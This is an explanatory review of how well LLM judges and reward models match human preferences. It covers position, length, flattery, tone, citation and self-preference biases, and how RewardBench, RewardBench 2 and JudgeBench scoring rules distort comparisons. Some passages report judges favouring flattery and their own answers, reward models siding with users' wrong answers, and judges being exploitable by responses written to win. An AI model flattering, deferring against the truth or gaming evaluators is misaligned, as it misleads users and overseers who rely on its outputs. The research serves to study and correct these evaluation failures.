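Judges have become much better at solving problems since 2023, but their agreement with people's preferences has changed much less. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on 2,391 of the original MT-Bench expert comparisons. The judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, excluding pairs that people had called a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 84.8% and GPT-5.4 83.6%, all close to GPT-4's 85%.

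The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4's figure also left out its ties and the verdicts that changed when the responses were shown in the opposite order. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the newer models' reasoning, so those models might do better in normal use. Still, the human votes probably limit the scores, since people disagree about many of these pairs. The same 21 judges' scores differed much more on a test with objectively correct answers.

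Kappa on the MT-Bench comparisons was only 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers attribute the gap between kappa and raw agreement to chance, but chance seems to explain only part of it. With a 50% chance baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, whereas its actual kappa was 0.51. Ties probably account for much of the remaining difference, because the raw figure excludes human ties and kappa appears to include them.

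Other recent results are lower. For *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), Chi, Hsu and colleagues collected 6,858 votes from people who had asked two anonymous models to build a web application and then tried both versions. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with 65.6% of the votes when it was given only the code. Adding a screenshot raised this to 67.6%, and a record of an AI agent using the applications raised it to 69.1%. Some of the disagreement therefore came from missing information: people had used the applications and the judge had not. But the other judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, did not improve significantly with the extra material.

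*LLMAdBench* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses. It reports that the best untrained judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, matched only about 48–50% of people's choices between A, B and a tie.

Agreement is much higher when the criteria are clear. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when not to act, GPT-5.4 matched the human majority on 97.1% of 277 responses. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), its verdicts on individual rubric items had a kappa of 0.715 with the majority of legal experts. Both tasks seem easier than judging which of two responses people would prefer.

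### When people disagree or are wrong

Studies often pool several people's ratings into one label and treat it as the truth. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects comparisons between judges and people. It reanalyzes three sets of software engineering ratings, covering code summaries, commit messages (short notes explaining a code change) and code readability. On nearly half of the commit messages, the six raters' scores spanned at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4.

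A pooled label is easier to match than one person's rating, because pooling smooths out individual quirks. If a study compares the judge with the pooled label but compares people with each other, the judge has an unfair advantage. To give people the same advantage, He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the others. By that standard, the best judge from each original study did worse than people overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

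Earlier work found that judges seem to outperform people on the most disputed items. Part of this apparent advantage comes from how researchers select the items. An item counts as disputed because its raters disagreed about it, so their agreement is bound to be low, while the judge's scores play no part in the selection. When He and colleagues put a held-out person in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that person showed the same apparent advantage.

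When the judge and a person disagree, either may be wrong. When an MT-Bench labeler's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the labeler GPT-4's explanation. Labelers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This suggests that some of GPT-4's apparent errors were human oversights. But the labelers read an argument for only one side, and a fluent argument can also persuade people of a wrong answer.

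Users and LLM judges sometimes disagree because they favor different qualities. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared users' votes on 500 pairs of data-analysis reports with the verdicts of three LLM judges. Users chose the report with more figures 13 points more often than the judges did, and the longer report 11 points more often. The judges gave more weight to validation, consistent numbers and statistical support. Neither preference is a mistake, since a user may need charts for a presentation and a judge can reasonably reward careful statistics.

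High agreement can also mislead because, as Bavaresco and colleagues point out, people and judges may share a bias. If both choose a confident but false answer, they will agree and both be wrong. Adding judges may not expose the bias. In *LLMAdBench*, five leading models from different companies agreed more with one another than with the three other judges, so their votes were not independent evidence. Tests can catch these shared errors, but only on questions with objectively correct answers.

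## What sways a verdict besides quality?

Researchers test for bias by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the responses, and checking whether the verdict changes. Bias is hard to separate from a preference for quality, because a longer response often contains more useful detail, and a judge that prefers its own responses may write better ones. The leading models of 2026 are mostly less sensitive to order than the judges of 2023 and 2024, and padding a weak response rarely helps it any more. But an emotional tone or an invented citation sways them at least as much as it swayed older judges.

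### Order of the responses

The order in which a judge sees two answers can sway its verdict when the answers are very similar. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of similar answers, with both answers in each pair written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs. It chose whichever answer came first for 30% and whichever came second for 5%. GPT-3.5 favored the first answer in 50% of pairs and Claude-v1 in 75%.

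Even people sometimes couldn't tell these answers apart, so the test probably overstates how often GPT-4 would flip in ordinary use. This tendency, called position bias, mostly affects close pairs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found the same pattern when six small models, including GPT-5.4 mini, compared texts that people had already ranked.

The most consistent judges in that study didn't necessarily produce the rankings closest to the human ranking. A judge that always chose the longer response would be perfectly consistent but often wrong. So the sample judgments that made GPT-4 more consistent didn't necessarily make it more accurate.

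Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave old and new judges the same prompts. Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers sent each original prompt twice and subtracted these chance changes from the changes seen after swapping. That left 37 changed verdicts per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o, and only 1 to 6 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Decision models did worse than those five, at 8 to 24, even though two of them were built on one of the five.

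Other recent tests found more position bias. Norman and colleagues measured a median flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, with the models' reasoning limited. They also measured how far each judge leaned towards one position overall. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of an even split on MT-Bench, while GPT-5.4 was about eight points away. (The two measures can disagree, because flips towards the first response and flips towards the second cancel out in the overall lean.)

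Summaries seem especially difficult to judge. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges that had to pick a winner flipped their verdicts on between 24% of pairs (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). Summaries of the same text are often close in quality, which may be part of the reason.

The favored position also varies. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that judges on average preferred the first response in all five languages it covered. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second position when judging summaries. Of the 908 comparisons in which order affected its verdict, it chose the second position in both orders in 794 and the first position in both orders in one. So a developer can't correct for position bias by assuming the first response has an advantage.

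The usual remedy is still to call the judge with the responses in both orders, but in a second paper called *Judging the Judges* (2026), this lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. This may be because a verdict that changes with the order is counted as a tie, which can't match a label that names a winner.

A reward model that scores each response separately can't be swayed by the order of the responses, but it can be sensitive to order within a single response. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions. Moving the correct option to different places in the list shifted the results by 2% to 28%.

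### Length

To test whether padding could mislead a judge, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then inserted the rephrased copy above the original. As a judge, GPT-4 preferred the padded version in two of the 23 cases (8.7%), while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred it in 21 (91.3%). All three correctly called two identical answers a tie.

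This test covers only crude padding. In ordinary comparisons the longer response may well be better, so counting how often a judge chooses it doesn't show whether the judge favors length or quality.

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate is meant to separate the effect of a response's quality from that of its length. Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the response, how much longer it is than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the length difference to zero, left everything else as it was, and averaged the predictions over all instructions. The result estimates what the win rate would have been if both models had written responses of equal length.

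As a simplified example that leaves out the instruction, suppose the regression gives a model 0.2 for quality and 0.6 for its extra length. These numbers are log-odds, which convert to probabilities in the same way as score differences in the Bradley–Terry model. Their sum, 0.8, converts to a 69% win rate. Without the length term, the win rate would be 55%, so most of the model's lead over 50% came from length.

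The correction made the benchmark much harder to influence through length. Dubois and colleagues asked one model to answer concisely, normally or in as much detail as possible. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. However, the regression can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may remove some of a real advantage when a model's responses are longer because they contain more of what users need. It also adjusts an average and doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong.

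Padding often counts against an answer with newer judges. Lukassen and colleagues took pairs of correct answers in which one was clearer than the other, and had GPT-4 Turbo pad one of them with redundant phrases such as "interestingly enough". Padding the worse answer changed 16 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo, two for GPT-4o, and at most three for the 2026 models. Padding the better answer changed seven for GPT-3.5 Turbo, four for GPT-4o, and 10 to 19 for the 2026 models. The prompt included an instruction to ignore length, but a reader might also prefer the shorter answer, so whether this is a bias is debatable.

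*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that judges penalize obvious filler, but that some reward added clauses that sound authoritative and add no information. Judges also differ in how much they favor length. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favored longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favored them 1.9 points less.

Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (at most 0.010) between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one prompt and one set of questions, and a simple correlation doesn't hold quality constant.

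Reward models' preference for length has changed in a similar way. Using school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues paired an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477 words). An older reward model picked the correct answer about half the time when it was concise and much more often when it was verbose. Several newer models were more likely to pick the incorrect answer when the correct one was verbose. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

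The researchers reduced both errors without retraining the model. They compared its internal activations for verbose and concise answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed the activations' component along that direction before the model computed its score. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

### Style, tone and citations

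Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on the same pairs of responses. A language model rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the models' choices with the majority's choice.

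LLM judges and reward models both favored vague responses more than people did. Reward models also favored jargon too much, and they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs testing vagueness and more than half of those testing jargon. LLM judges were more biased toward flattery than reward models were, choosing the flattering response about 75–85% of the time when people chose it about 50%. Reward models were close to people on flattery and on lists.

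Some of the reward models' preferences probably come from their training data. When only one response in a training pair used a list, people had chosen the one with the list 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated response loses, but this lowered the models' disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Reward models can also defer to users without any flattery. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models sided with the user 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure".

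Lukassen and colleagues ran several related tests on LLM judges. In one, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote a response in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone without changing its conclusion. In others, the researchers added an invented citation or a note claiming that most people preferred the worse response. The table gives the number of verdicts per 100 that changed beyond chance.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 models |
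|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, either response | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |
| Invented citation on the better response | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
| Invented citation on the worse response | 13 | 12 | 9–32 |
| Claimed majority for the worse response | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |

The claimed majority hardly affected the newer judges. The other changes did, though it isn't clear that all these reactions are mistakes. An angry explanation may also be less clear, and a judge has good reason to distrust a response with a made-up source. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real citations could settle whether the reaction to citations is a mistake.

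People can also exploit a judge's preferences deliberately, so accuracy on ordinary responses is no guarantee of accuracy on responses written to win.

### The judge's own responses

In the 2023 data, GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher when Claude-v1 was the judge. Zheng and colleagues thought these gaps weren't enough to show that models favor their own responses, because both judges also favored some other models more than people did, GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself, and the data were limited. A controlled test would have required rewriting a response in another model's style without changing its quality, which is very hard to do.

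Later studies found ways to control for quality without rewriting anything. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a more trusted "gold" score from the score a judge gives its own response, so a high score for a good response doesn't count as evidence of bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses questions that the judge itself got wrong, and compares how often the judge favors its own wrong answer with how often it favors a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. A judge that can't solve a problem may approve any model's wrong answer, so only the extra approval for its own counts as self-preference.

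*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures self-preference on medical answers by comparing how a judge and a panel of outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than the panel did, and the effect remained after adjusting for answer order and how generous each judge was. Judges also favored answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount. Hiding the models' names made little difference, and the bias was about 8% smaller when the names were shown.

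By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that self-preference in its blind test was no longer significant after controls for quality and for the judge's strictness. Scores did shift when the researchers labeled identical material as the judge's own or as another model's. The two studies may be compatible, because this blind test used choices the models had made, which may carry less recognizable style than a full medical answer.

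Style may matter because judges tend to favor text they can easily predict, which usually includes their own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies that adjust for quality and still find that judges favor models from their own family, or models that behave similarly. The tendency to favor predictable text would also explain this preference. The safest choice is therefore a judge from a different family than any of the systems being compared.

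Biases that sway individual verdicts may have little effect on how accurately models are ranked. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) used verdicts from OpenAI judges to rank models on benchmarks with known answers. Correcting for a preference for OpenAI models, or for the influence of length and formatting, barely changed how well the rankings matched the models' true accuracy. This may not hold for open-ended tasks, where the judge has no correct answer to look for.

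A reward model that only outputs scores can still prefer a particular language model's style, even though it has no responses of its own to favor. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of each of ten language models and compared this with the response's reward. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, but each reward model had stronger correlations with particular language models, between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative. They also cite earlier work in which reward models ranked responses from their own base model's lineage slightly higher.

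### Questions the judge can't answer

A judge can also make mistakes because it can't produce the correct answer, or because it can but fails to use it when reading the responses. On Zheng and colleagues' mathematics questions, GPT-4 failed in 14 of 20 cases. Having it solve the problem before judging reduced the failures to six, and giving it a reference answer it had written separately reduced them to three.

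Those reference answers were less reliable than this result suggests. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) checked GPT-4's reference answers for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

The researchers corrected these references and added 160 new business and finance questions, for which professionals wrote the reference answers. Experts then marked 1,200 responses from six models as correct or incorrect. In the pairwise test, each judge had to pick the correct response from a pair containing one correct and one incorrect response. It did this with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, or with the human-written reference. Here is GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

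| Reference in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o was a good judge mainly on questions it could answer. Using its own answer as a reference helped a little on those questions and seemed to hurt on the others, because it was then checking responses against a wrong answer. A human-written reference almost eliminated the difference between the two sets of questions. With a human-written reference, Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, scored 0.63 on the questions it had answered incorrectly, twice what GPT-4o scored without a reference on the questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly.

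A reference answer helps mostly because it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement averaged over five judges was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked, and 0.69 with human-written answers. When the researchers edited the human-written answers to make them wrong, agreement fell to 0.21. A developer can save effort by having a model write the references, but someone still needs to check them.

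A judge's lack of knowledge and its self-preference also reinforce each other. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers, especially without a human-written reference. This makes sense because a model that makes a mistake when answering is likely to repeat it when judging.

Reward models have the same weakness. The study tested the five that scored highest on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and all five did worse than the weakest judge that was given a human-written reference. Some reward models, and some judges without references, did no better than formulas that count the words a response shares with the reference.

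The judges in this study date from 2024, and newer models can answer far more questions. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues measured raw agreement of 66.7% for GPT-4o, 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The problem may persist, though, because developers also use judges on questions that are hard for the newest models.

### Language

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on professionally translated exam questions in 15 languages. Each judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. When both answers were in the same language, accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian languages and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges' accuracy was close to chance. The amount of available text can't fully explain this, because judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese. The gaps were smaller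 in mathematics and engineering than in psychology, business and economics.

When one answer was in English and the other wasn't, most judges leaned towards the English one, whether or not it was correct. The language of the answers generally mattered more than the language of the question. Judges' tendency to favor text they find predictable explained only part of this preference, because they still leaned towards English when they found both answers equally predictable.

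Pointwise scoring doesn't reliably avoid the problem. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges were inconsistent on the same material across languages, particularly in languages with little training data.

Two of the seven judges that Zhou and colleagues tested were trained for judging, though none was a reward model that outputs a score. One of the two, M-Prometheus, was trained in several languages. In the mixed-language test it was the most accurate open model in English but fell behind in other languages, possibly because both responses in each of its training pairs were in the same language. For now, translating both responses into the same language would at least remove the direct advantage of English, though translation can introduce errors.

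### Repetition after the final answer

Some models keep writing after they have finished answering. They repeat their last sentence or write out the question and answer again. Remeli and Hardt call this echo, and they found it in 65% of the answers to one reasoning benchmark.

To test whether echo itself affects verdicts, they took 500 pairs from that benchmark and added three copies of the question and answer to the end of one response. The judge was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. When both answers were correct or both were wrong, o3 chose answer A 65% of the time without the echo, 29% when A had it, and 81% when B had it. When only one answer was correct, the echo had no clear effect.

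In 2023, a repeated list made a response more attractive to two of the three judges, but here repetition made a response much less attractive. The tests differ, since the 2023 version rephrased the list and put the extra text first, but the change in results fits how newer judges treat padding.

Penalizing echo can help a judge rank models, because models that echoed more also tended to be wrong more often, but it is a poor reason to choose between two correct answers. Remeli and Hardt didn't test reward models for echo. The closest evidence is in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which cites research on reward models that favor redundant whitespace and invented supporting details. It also argues that correcting one such bias can push a model in training towards another.

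## Why can a judge's percentage not be compared directly with a reward model's?

Even an unbiased judge's percentage may not be comparable with a reward model's, because the two numbers may measure different things or use different rules for what counts as a correct verdict. A researcher who has the raw verdicts and scores can fix most of this by recomputing both percentages in the same way. Two differences are harder to remove: a judge usually reads both responses together while a reward model reads them one at a time, and the test labels or training data may favor one of the two evaluators.

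### Win rates and probabilities

Suppose systems X and Y each answer 100 prompts, and on every prompt 60% of people prefer X's response. A judge that always picks the response most people prefer will pick X 100 times, so X's win rate is 100%. A perfectly calibrated reward model gives X a 60% chance of being preferred on every prompt, so X's average is 60%.

Both evaluators are correct, but they measure different things. The judge only picks a winner, so its verdict on a prompt is the same whether people split 60–40 or 99–1 in favor of that response. Its 100% is the share of prompts on which most people prefer X, while the reward model's 60% is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers X on a randomly chosen prompt.

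The judge's accuracy depends on whether each label records one person's vote or the majority's choice. The same verdicts match 60% of the individual votes and 100% of the majority choices.

No formula converts one percentage into the other, because the same reward-model average can go with different judge win rates. Suppose 60% of people prefer X on every prompt. The reward model's average is 60%, but a judge that always picks the response most people prefer gives X a win rate of 100%. If instead 90% of people prefer X on half of the prompts and 30% prefer it on the other half, the reward model's average is still 60%, but the judge picks X on only half of the prompts, so X's win rate is 50%.

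This is the easiest problem to fix. The researcher can ignore the size of the reward model's probabilities and count how often it scores X higher, which gives 100% in the first case and 50% in the second, the same as the judge. Or the researcher can get a probability from the judge for each pair, as AlpacaEval does, and average those, but that helps only if the judge's probabilities match the share of people who prefer each response.

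### Flips, ties and missing verdicts

Even pairwise accuracy, which is the share of correct picks for both kinds of evaluator, can be difficult to compare because a judge doesn't always make a clear pick.

Suppose a judge evaluates 100 labelled pairs, each in both orders. It is right both times on 60 pairs, wrong both times on 10, and right in only one order on the other 30. A reward model scores the same responses and is right on 75 pairs.

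| How the flips count | Judge's score | Judge's chance baseline | Reward model's 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As errors | 60 of 100, or 60% | 25% | Wins |
| As half a point each | 75 of 100, or 75% | 50% | Ties |
| Not at all (dropped) | 60 of 70, or 86% | 50% | Loses |

The judge is the same in all three rows. The chance baselines are the scores of a judge that tosses a coin for every call. It would be right twice on 25% of pairs, wrong twice on 25%, and flip on the other 50%. If flips count as errors, it scores 25%. If flips earn half a point, it scores 25% plus half of 50%, which is 50%. If flips are dropped, it also scores 50%, because it is right on half of the remaining pairs. A reward model that gave random scores would get 50% in all three rows, because it has no flips.

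Counting flips as errors puts the judge at a disadvantage compared with a reward model. When the judge can't tell which of two responses is better, its verdict often changes with the order in which they are shown, and it gets no credit for the pair. A reward model that can't tell either will still give two slightly different scores, and the better response will get the higher one about half the time.

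Giving the judge half a point when its verdict flips with the order of the responses comes closest to treating the judge and the reward model equally. The result is the same as averaging the judge's accuracy over the two orders. It is also the accuracy a developer could expect from calling the judge once per pair with the responses in random order, and a reward model also gets one try at each pair.

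Dropping the pairs where the judge flips (changes its verdict when the two responses swap positions) is unfair if the reward model is still scored on them, because they are the hardest pairs for the judge. Suppose a judge and an equally capable reward model are tested on 100 pairs. The judge is consistent on 70 of them, and both models get 60 of those 70 right. The reward model guesses on the other 30 and gets 15 right. Its accuracy is 75%, while the judge's is 86%. If the researcher drops the 30 pairs for both, each scores 86%.

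Even then, the pairs left out are the ones the judge skipped, and other pairs may be harder for the reward model. A fairer comparison lets each evaluator skip its own 30 hardest pairs, which for the reward model are the 30 with the smallest difference between the two responses' scores. The researcher should then report the share skipped along with the accuracy.

The same question arises when software can't read a verdict. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two sizes of Rubric-RM, a model that compares two responses using a list of criteria. The results on one set of pairs were as follows.

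| | Readable verdicts | Accuracy, unreadable verdicts counted as wrong | Accuracy, readable verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM-4B | 62.7% | 32.2% | 51.3% |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 39.6% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

The smaller model scores higher in one column and the larger model in the other. A reward model always returns a number, so it can't lose points by failing to give an answer.

A limit on output length can have a similar effect. The Indian company Gnani.AI trained a judge that reasons before giving a verdict. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) report in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* that the judge's JudgeBench score fell from 88.3 to 83.7 when they capped its output at 4,096 tokens, because some responses ended before the verdict. The 4.6-point drop reflects the cap and is weak evidence of how well the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones.

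A researcher who has the verdict from every call can correct for these differences, but a published percentage isn't enough. If a judge scores 60% with flips counted as errors, the other 40% of pairs could be all consistent mistakes, all flips, or a mix. If flips earned half a point instead, the judge's score could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

### The rules in RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench

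Three of the best-known benchmarks publish results for judges and reward models side by side, and each has different rules.

| | How a reward model earns a point | How a judge earns a point | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Scores the chosen response above the rejected one | Picks the chosen response | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | Scores the correct response above three incorrect ones | Picks the correct response from all four, or rates it highest when rating each one alone | 25% |
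| JudgeBench | Scores the correct response above the incorrect one | Picks the correct response in both orders, or in one order with a tie in the other | 50% for a reward model, 25% for a judge that never ties |

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues built in 2024, has the simplest rule, but its overall score is a weighted average of five sections. Four of them (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning) count equally. The fifth, Prior Sets, consists of older preference tests and counts half as much as each of the others. Several of the judges have no result for Prior Sets, so their overall score is the average of the other four sections.

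At the top of the table, ArmoRM, a reward model, has an overall score of 89.0, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as a judge, has 88.1. ArmoRM's score includes its worst section, Prior Sets, where it scored 74.3, while Gemini's leaves that section out. On the four sections they share, ArmoRM averages 90.8 and Gemini 88.1, so ArmoRM's lead is 2.7 points instead of 0.9.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of testing a judge. In the ranking version, the judge sees the prompt with all four responses and picks the best. In the rating version, it sees one response at a time and rates it from 1 to 10. If the correct response ties for the top rating, the judge gets half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. This partial credit matters because the judges often gave several of the four responses the same rating, while a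 reward model almost never does because its scores have many decimal places.

The researchers ran each judge both ways and published the better result, to give judges their best chance while there is no agreed way to prompt them. This is reasonable, but it slightly favors judges, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be a little too high. Judges may also have lost points in the Safety domain, where some companies' safety filters may have blocked requests before the judge could answer.

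Ties, one of the six domains in RewardBench 2, is scored differently. Its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers. An evaluator does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The final RewardBench 2 score is therefore not quite an accuracy. Ties makes up a sixth of it because the six domains count equally, even though Ties has only 102 of the 1,865 prompts.

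Other researchers who use the benchmark may change the scoring rule again. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), a judge compares the correct response with each of the three incorrect ones, in both orders, and gets credit only if it picks the correct response all six times. A judge that picked at random would succeed on 1 in 64 prompts, or 1.6%, while a reward model that gave random scores would get 25% on the same prompts.

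*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on 350 pairs of responses, each with one objectively correct and one incorrect response, covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The judge sees each pair in both orders. It gets the pair right if both verdicts are correct, or if one is correct and the other is a tie. It gets the pair wrong if it prefers a different response when the order changes or if it declares a tie both times, because the researchers take both as signs that the judge is guessing or can't tell the responses apart. A reward model scores each response once, and the response with the higher score counts as its choice.

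Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the score for random guessing for every model, so they describe GPT-4o's 51% with the simplest prompt as no better than chance. But under their rule, a judge that tossed a coin on every call would score 25%, and one that chose at random between the first response, the second and a tie would score 33%. A judge that always chose the first response would score zero. A guesser reaches 50% only if it sticks to the same guess when the responses change places, for instance by always choosing the longer one. GPT-4o was therefore doing more than guessing, although it was still poor at the task.

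The paper also compares judges directly with reward models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 41% as a judge, and a reward model built from it scored 62%. These percentages don't show that the reward model is better, though it may well be. If most of the judge's failures were flips, giving half a point for each flip would raise its score to as much as 70%.

### Reading both responses or one at a time

Even with the same pairs and the same rule, a judge has both responses in its input when it evaluates them, while a reward model scores each response without access to the other.

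RM-Bench tests whether evaluators put substance before style. As *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it, every prompt comes with three correct and three incorrect responses. Each group has a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed version with formatting. Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. In the "hard" comparisons, the correct response has the plainer style.

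A reward model scores each of the six responses, and those six scores determine all nine comparisons. If it scores one correct response much too low, it can get all three comparisons involving that response wrong. A judge makes each comparison separately, so its nine results don't have to fit a single ranking of the six responses. In the *Open Rubric System* version, the judge makes 18 calls to cover both orders of each pair.

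Raj and colleagues' judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, but they warned that this is "not directly comparable with scalar reward-model scores", because their judge compares responses in pairs. Their results table includes only one other model, a much larger judge that also writes its verdicts. Their judge outputs a helpfulness score for each response along with a ranking, but it produces those scores after reading both responses, whereas a reward model scores each response alone.

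Seeing both responses can help a judge a great deal. Many of the coding pairs in RewardBench differ by only one or two tokens, so a judge can find the line where the two programs differ and work out which version is right. A reward model scores each program separately, so it has to give the faulty one a lower score without any hint about where the fault is, or whether there is one.

Seeing both responses together can also make the judge less accurate, because the judge may be swayed by their order or copy a mistake from one of them, as GPT-4 did with the miscounted integers. A researcher therefore can't correct for the difference in format by subtracting a fixed number of points from either score.

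Having the judge rate one response at a time, as in the rating version of RewardBench 2, fixes this mismatch because both evaluators then work from the same information. However, most developers don't use judges this way. The judge also tends to give tied ratings, which again raises the question of how to count ties.

The label "judge" or "reward model" doesn't always tell a reader whether an evaluator takes in one response at a time or two. PairRM, one of the models in RewardBench, was trained on preference data like any other reward model but takes in two responses at once. Lambert and colleagues left it out of their charts of reward-model scores for that reason. A results table should therefore state what each evaluator received as input.

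Raj and colleagues are right that a gap between a pairwise judge's score and a scalar reward model's can't be attributed to the models alone, since the format may have caused it. But a developer who only wants to know which procedure picks the better response more often can treat the format as part of the procedure.

### Two candidates or four

Random guessing is right half the time with two candidates, but a quarter of the time with one correct response among four, as in most of RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues chose four partly because a lower baseline leaves more room between chance and a good score.

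The extra candidates also make the task harder for evaluators that aren't guessing. An evaluator that is right on 80% of pairs has to place the correct response above three others to get a four-way question right. If the three comparisons were independent, it would succeed 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. They aren't quite independent, because a high score for the correct response helps in all three.

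The Bradley–Terry model gives a better estimate. An 80% chance of winning means that the correct response is four times as strong as an incorrect one. Extended to four responses, the model divides the correct response's strength by the sum of all the strengths:

4 / (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 57%

A score of 57% on a four-way test can reflect the same ability as 80% on a two-way test. By the same calculation, 75% on a four-way test corresponds to 90% on a two-way test. Malik and colleagues report that leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The new prompts are also harder, but the larger number of candidates could explain a good part of the drop.

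The formula for kappa can adjust for the different baselines. It places 75% on pairs and 62.5% on sets of four at the same point, halfway between chance and a perfect score. It doesn't adjust for how hard the wrong answers are to recognize, so two-way and four-way results are still only roughly comparable.

A better repair is to put the same question to both evaluators. A reward model's four scores can be turned into three pairwise results, one for each wrong response, without running it again. This isn't possible with a judge's choice from four, because if it picked a wrong response, nobody knows whether it would have preferred the correct one to the other two. The simplest options are therefore to compare both evaluators on the four-way question or to call the judge again on pairs.

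### Where the labels and test pairs come from

A benchmark can score every evaluator by the same rule and still favor one kind, because its labels depend on who or what decided which response was better. RewardBench draws on many sources, and several of them are connected to one kind of evaluator.

| Source of the pairs | Number | Evaluators it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval: a response from a model with a high win rate and one from a weaker model | 290 | Could help GPT-4 judges a little |
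| MT-Bench: a response that GPT-4 rated highly and one that it rated lower | 105 | Could help GPT-4 judges |
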